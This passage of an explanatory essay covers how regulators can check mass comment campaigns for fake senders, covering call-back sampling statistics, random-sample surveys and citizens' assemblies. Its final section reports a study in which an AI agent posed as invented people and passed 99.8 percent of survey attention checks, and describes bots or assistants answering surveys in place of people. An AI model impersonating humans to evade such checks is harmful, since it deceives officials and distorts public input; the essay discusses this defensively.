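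But the five who replied were self-selected, and the other 167 could all be genuine senders or all be victims. Without assumptions about those 167, the false share among the 172 could be anywhere from 1.7 percent (3 of 172) to 98.8 percent (170 of 172).

The 172 may not represent the 20,000 either. According to Planning Magazine, the district contacted people after reviewing the emails' language patterns and metadata. If staff picked the most suspicious messages, the sample would make the batch look worse than it was.

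A Sierra Club campaigner also reached four people on the list, and all four said they hadn't sent the emails, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a repost of a Fast Company article. These answers can't safely be combined with the district's replies to give seven denials out of nine, because the Sierra Club supported the rules, the campaigner may not have chosen names at random, and some of the four could be people the district had already reached.

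CiviClick, which ran the campaign, denies sending any email without consent. A person who tapped a link weeks earlier might have forgotten doing so, but it is less likely that several people forgot. So some of the messages were almost certainly false, but the check can't show whether it was a few dozen or most of them.

### A newspaper asks nearly a million people

The Wall Street Journal had tried the same thing on a much larger scale in 2017, working with the research firm Mercury Analytics. It sent surveys to nearly a million people, most of them named in the FCC's net neutrality docket, and nearly 7,800 replied that the comments in their names were fake. Hot Air's *Astroturf* (2017) quotes these totals from the Journal's article. Less than 1 percent of the people asked said their comments were fake, but that isn't the rate of fraud, because those who didn't answer may or may not have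 written the comments in their names.

One part of the survey used a random sample, so it gives a proper rate. In *Millions of People Post Comments on Federal Regulations. Many Are Fake*, Grimaldi and Overberg (2017) describe a sample of 2,757 people whose email addresses were used to post 818,000 identical comments in favour of repeal. Of those sampled, 72 percent said they had nothing to do with the comments. The margin of sampling error is less than two percentage points either way.

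De-duplication could not have revealed this. The New York investigation later uncovered fabricated consents, so most of the people who denied involvement were probably right rather than forgetful. The 72 percent applies only to that one comment, though, not to the other 21 million or so in the docket.

Wall Street Journal reporter James Grimaldi said in NPR's *'WSJ' Analysis Shows Fake Comments Submitted To Government Agencies* (2017) that the newspaper had found fake comments at five agencies. One was the Department of Labor, which was reconsidering a rule requiring financial advisers to act in their clients' interests. ThinkAdvisor (2017) reports that Mercury Analytics sent a survey to 345 people, drawn from more than 3,100 whose names were on comments criticising the rule and who seemed to have no link to industry or consumer groups. Fifty replied, and 20 of them said they had never sent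 a comment.

The table compares this with the South Coast check. The last row assumes that everyone who replied without denying the comment had sent it.

| | South Coast | Department of Labor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People contacted | 172 | 345 |
| Replies | 5 | 50 |
| Denials | 3 | 20 |
| Denials as a share of replies | 60% | 40% |
| 95% interval, if the repliers were a random sample | 15–95% | 26–55% |
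| Range with no assumption about the silent | 1.7–98.8% | 5.8–91.3% |

Fifty replies give a far narrower interval than five, but the range in the last row is still very wide because 85 percent of the people contacted in the Labor survey did not reply. Contacting all 3,100 at the same reply rate would have produced about 450 answers and a narrow interval, but the range in the last row would have barely changed. An official with a limited budget should therefore spend it on raising the reply rate in a small sample rather than on a bigger mailing.

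In an Ohio case, the truth seems to have been near the top of the range. A state commission received form letters in favour of fracking in state parks. Hendrickson's *Ohio commission approves fracking in state parks and wildlife areas* reports that more than a hundred people said they had not given permission for their names to be used. Campaigners who opposed the drilling contacted people named on the letters, and describe what they found in News From The States' *Ohio Oil and Gas Land Management Commission must remove deceptive letters*. Two people said they had submitted the comment and four couldn't remember. Some of the others were children, and many did not know what fracking was.

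A hundred denials would prove only that about 9 percent of the 1,100 letters were false. But the campaigners say the state attorney general later confirmed that an advocacy group, the Consumer Energy Alliance, had collected all 1,100 people's details for another purpose and used them without their knowledge. The commission voted to allow the fracking while the attorney general was still investigating.

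### How to run a better check

Ana's housing board could do much better than South Coast did, at little expense. Suppose it wants to know how many of the several thousand comments from the campaign platform are false:

1. **It draws names at random from the whole batch.** Staff can also contact people whose comments look odd, but they should leave those answers out of the estimate.
2. **It uses a channel that the platform doesn't control.** The board could write to the street address, or phone a number from its own records, instead of using email addresses that the platform supplied.
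3. **It asks a neutral question.** The letter shows the full comment and asks, "Did you send this, or agree that someone could send it for you?" The answers are yes, no and not sure. Asking whether someone has stolen the person's name would invite a yes.
4. **It tries several times.** A letter comes first, then a reminder, a phone call and perhaps a visit.
5. **It asks whether the text says what the person thinks.** This is a separate question from whether they authorised it.

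An example from the Journal's survey shows why the fifth step matters. Gloria Burney, an 87-year-old retired speech therapist in Los Angeles, was named on a comment supporting the net neutrality rules. The comment matched her view, but she said she never wrote it. Ana might have the opposite problem. She did ask her assistant to write to the board, but she would object if she saw her comment filed under "oppose".

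Someone can also approve a message without comparing it with their own view. CiviClick says its software asks people questions, such as how a tax increase would affect their budget, and writes an email from the answers. A person who remembers answering the questions would truthfully confirm the email even if it overstated what they said.

Undelivered letters can also point to fake addresses. One FCC comment came from "Elzor The Blarghmaster" at an address in Maywood, Illinois, and a postal carrier there said no such address could be found. Looking names up in public records is an easier first step, though it won't catch stolen names. Reporters did this with the comments against the Ohio solar farm, and Solar Builder's *Did fake public comments cancel a 94 MW Ohio solar project?* says they found seven more potentially fake ones after the first 34.

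To allow for bad memory, the board could include some people it knows sent a comment, perhaps because they discussed it with staff. Suppose 5 percent of these people say no. If 40 percent of the main sample also say no, part of that is forgetting, and the board can work out the false share *f* from:

0.40 = *f* + 0.05 × (1 − *f*)

This gives 36.8 percent. The correction is small here, but if only 6 percent of the sample had said no, nearly all of those people could have just forgotten.

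An unexpected call from a government office can look like a scam, so the comment form should warn people that the board may contact them and give a number they can ring to check. The board also has to finish its calls before it votes.

### How many answers are enough?

Suppose 59 people answer and all confirm their comments. If 5 percent of the batch were false, the chance of picking 59 genuine comments in a row would be 0.95 to the power of 59, or 4.8 percent. The board can therefore rule out a false share of 5 percent or more at 95 percent confidence. This holds whether the batch has 4,000 comments or four million.

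At a 40 percent reply rate, getting 59 answers takes about 148 contacts. At 15 minutes each, that is 37 hours of work. At South Coast's reply rate of 3 percent, it would take about 2,030 contacts. To rule out a false share of 1 percent instead of 5, the board needs 299 answers without a denial. A single denial among the 59 wouldn't prove a large fraud, but it would raise the upper limit on the false share from 5 percent to about 8.

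All of this assumes that people who answer resemble those who don't, which is doubtful. Someone who cares about heat pumps may be glad to hear from the board, while someone whose name was used without permission may throw away a letter about a rule they have never heard of, or may be furious and reply the same day. The table shows the effect for 1,000 comments, 300 of them false.

| | Genuine senders reply more | Victims reply more |
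| --- | --- | --- |
| Replies from the 700 genuine senders | 350 (50%) | 140 (20%) |
| Replies from the 300 victims | 60 (20%) | 150 (50%) |
| False share among replies | 15% | 52% |

The true figure is 30 percent in both columns. Repeated contact helps because it leaves fewer people silent and lets staff compare those who answered the first letter with those who answered only the third. If the denial rate climbs with each attempt, the people who never answered probably include many more victims.

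The board should use a check like this to judge the batch as a whole. If 40 percent of the answers are denials, the board should stop citing the platform's total. It shouldn't throw out comments from people who didn't reply, since many of those comments may be genuine.

### Asking people who never wrote

Christopher Cabaldon, the California state senator behind SB 1159 and a former mayor, asked Planning Magazine, "how do I know what really matters to the public anymore?" Even a perfect call-back check covers only people whose names are on messages, and most of the public never writes to a regulator. An official who wants to know what the rest think has to ask them directly.

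In a *random-sample survey*, the organisers choose whom to ask, and every resident has a known chance of selection, which lets the organisers calculate a margin of error. Nobody knows how likely each resident of Los Angeles was to email the air district, so officials can't calculate a margin of error for residents' opinions from 20,000 emails.

The sample can be surprisingly small. For a margin of 5 points at 95 percent confidence, the number of answers needed is:

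*n* = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² = 384.2

The board would round this up to 385. The 1.96 sets the confidence level, and the two 0.5s stand for an evenly divided public, which is the hardest case to measure. The same 385 answers would be enough for a city of 50,000 or for the 17 million people in the South Coast district. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many answers.

Reaching a true cross-section is harder than applying the formula. AP-NORC's *Study Methodology* (2020) describes a national panel that draws households at random from a list of addresses and contacts them by post, email, telephone and personal visits. The list covers about 97 percent of American households but leaves out people whose only address is a post office box, some homes missing from the postal service's files, and some new buildings. People on the list may not take part, so a survey has the same problem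 with non-response as a call-back check.

A survey like this is strong on the facts that are hardest to get from letters. The board starts from real homes and the tenants answer for themselves, so it knows who is responding. It learns which side tenants across the whole city take, including those who are content or too busy to write. It can also learn something about how much they care by asking about trade-offs, such as whether they would accept $20 a month more in rent for lower heating bills. People can still exaggerate, but the survey at least records the tenants who say they don't mind either way, who hardly ever send letters.

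### What the questions leave out

A survey is weak on the fifth fact, what people know and why they think as they do, because its questions cover only what its designers have thought of. If nobody at the board has realised that installation could cut off hot water for a week, the survey won't include a question about it, and 385 people can answer every question honestly without the board finding out.

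A closed question can also hide a misunderstanding. In interviews for the Valley Air District, an air regulator in California, 28 of 31 people said they had heard of its Healthy Air Living programme. When interviewers asked them to describe it, some got it wrong, for example by saying it ran only in summer. A yes-or-no survey would have shown 90 percent awareness. Most interviewees also wanted to balance health against cost, a view they could not have expressed by choosing "support" or "oppose".

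A question can also rest on a false premise. The suspicious emails in the Bay Area asked the air district to study its rules' social and economic effects. According to the Sierra Club, which supports the rules, the law already requires such studies and the district routinely does them. If a pollster asked residents whether the district should study the economic effects before acting, most would probably say yes, and a campaign could present their answers as public demand for a delay.

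A survey also gives poor information about small groups. Suppose 2 percent of tenants have a medical condition that makes a week without hot water dangerous. A sample of 385 would contain about eight of them. If four of the eight opposed the rule, the 95 percent interval for opposition within the group would run from 16 to 84 percent. If only one tenant in a thousand were affected, the survey would have about a two in three chance of including none of them. One of those tenants could tell the board about the danger in a single letter.

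Letters and surveys work best together. Letters can alert the board to a problem, and a survey can then estimate how many people have it. If the group is very small, the board would do better to find the people in it through doctors or a patients' association and talk to them.

### A panel chosen by lot

Many people surveyed about heat pumps will never have thought about them before, and some will make up an opinion on the spot. A *citizens' assembly* gives its members time to form one. The organisers select people by lot, usually adjusting the group to match the population on traits such as age, sex and region. The members hear from experts and affected people, discuss the issue over several days and then vote on recommendations.

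The best-known example is Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018, which had 99 citizens and a chair. It recommended removing the near-total ban on abortion from the constitution. About two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum in May 2018.

An assembly shows an official the reasons and conditions behind people's views, which a survey mostly doesn't. Members of a heat pump assembly could ask an installer how long the water would be off, learn that temporary supplies exist, and support the rule only if landlords had to provide them. They could also call Ana as a witness, and she might raise a fact the official hadn't foreseen.

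But the result describes what a group of people came to think after several days of study, and people who haven't studied the issue may disagree. If the board needs to know whether tenants will let the installers in next winter, the tenants' present opinions matter more. An assembly is also a small sample. Even with 100 members chosen at random, the vote would have a margin of error of about 10 points, and the membership isn't fully random because many people decline the invitation. Whoever picks the experts and writes the briefing papers also has a good deal of influence, much like an assistant that chooses what to tell Ana before she decides.

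A full assembly would usually be excessive for a single local rule. Twenty-five tenants meeting on two Saturdays could still find the hot water problem before the board voted, though the tenants' own vote wouldn't reliably show what the city as a whole thinks.

### When an AI agent fills in the questionnaire

Surveys are an alternative to letters only if humans answer them. Many online surveys accept anyone who signs up and pay a small reward for each completed questionnaire, so someone can make money by running software that answers hundreds of them. A campaign can use the same method to change a survey's result.

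For *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answered surveys as an invented person. The agent took on that person's age, education and background, wrote in a matching style and kept track of its earlier answers. It passed 99.8 percent of standard attention checks, the trick questions researchers use to screen out careless people and simple bots. Models have become much more capable since then, so survey designers can't expect harder puzzles to protect them for long.

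Real respondents also delegate part of the work to AI. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that about a third of participants on a paid research platform said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. This is a serious loss for the board, because open-ended answers are the part of a survey most likely to bring up something like the hot water.

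A few false answers can change the result. Suppose 200 of 385 people in an open online survey support the heat pump rule, or 52 percent. Adding sixteen invented opponents would turn that majority into a minority, with 200 in favor and 201 against. The margin of error would look slightly better because the sample would be larger.

Contacting people by address removes the easiest version of this attack. If the board posts 1,000 letters, each with a code that works once, it can receive at most 1,000 answers, each from someone who has a letter sent to a real home. A campaign can't add more answers by running more software. It would have to get the codes by taking letters from doorsteps or paying people for them.

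The code shows that the letter reached someone, but not who answered. Ana could photograph the letter and tell her assistant to fill in the form, and the board might then receive a prediction of her view instead of her own answer. A phone interview is better, though an assistant that takes her calls could answer that too. If an interviewer meets her in person, the board knows that a person is answering, and the interviewer can ask what she means by "I don't mind".

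Visits are expensive, and they miss tenants who work nights or won't open the door to an official. People also sometimes tell an interviewer what they think sounds respectable. Instead of visiting everyone, the board could collect most answers by post and online, choose 50 of the addresses at random for interviews in person, and compare the two sets. If the online answers were more uniform, or leaned clearly to one side, the board would have reason to look for the agents behind them. With only 50 interviews, though, it could detect only a large difference.
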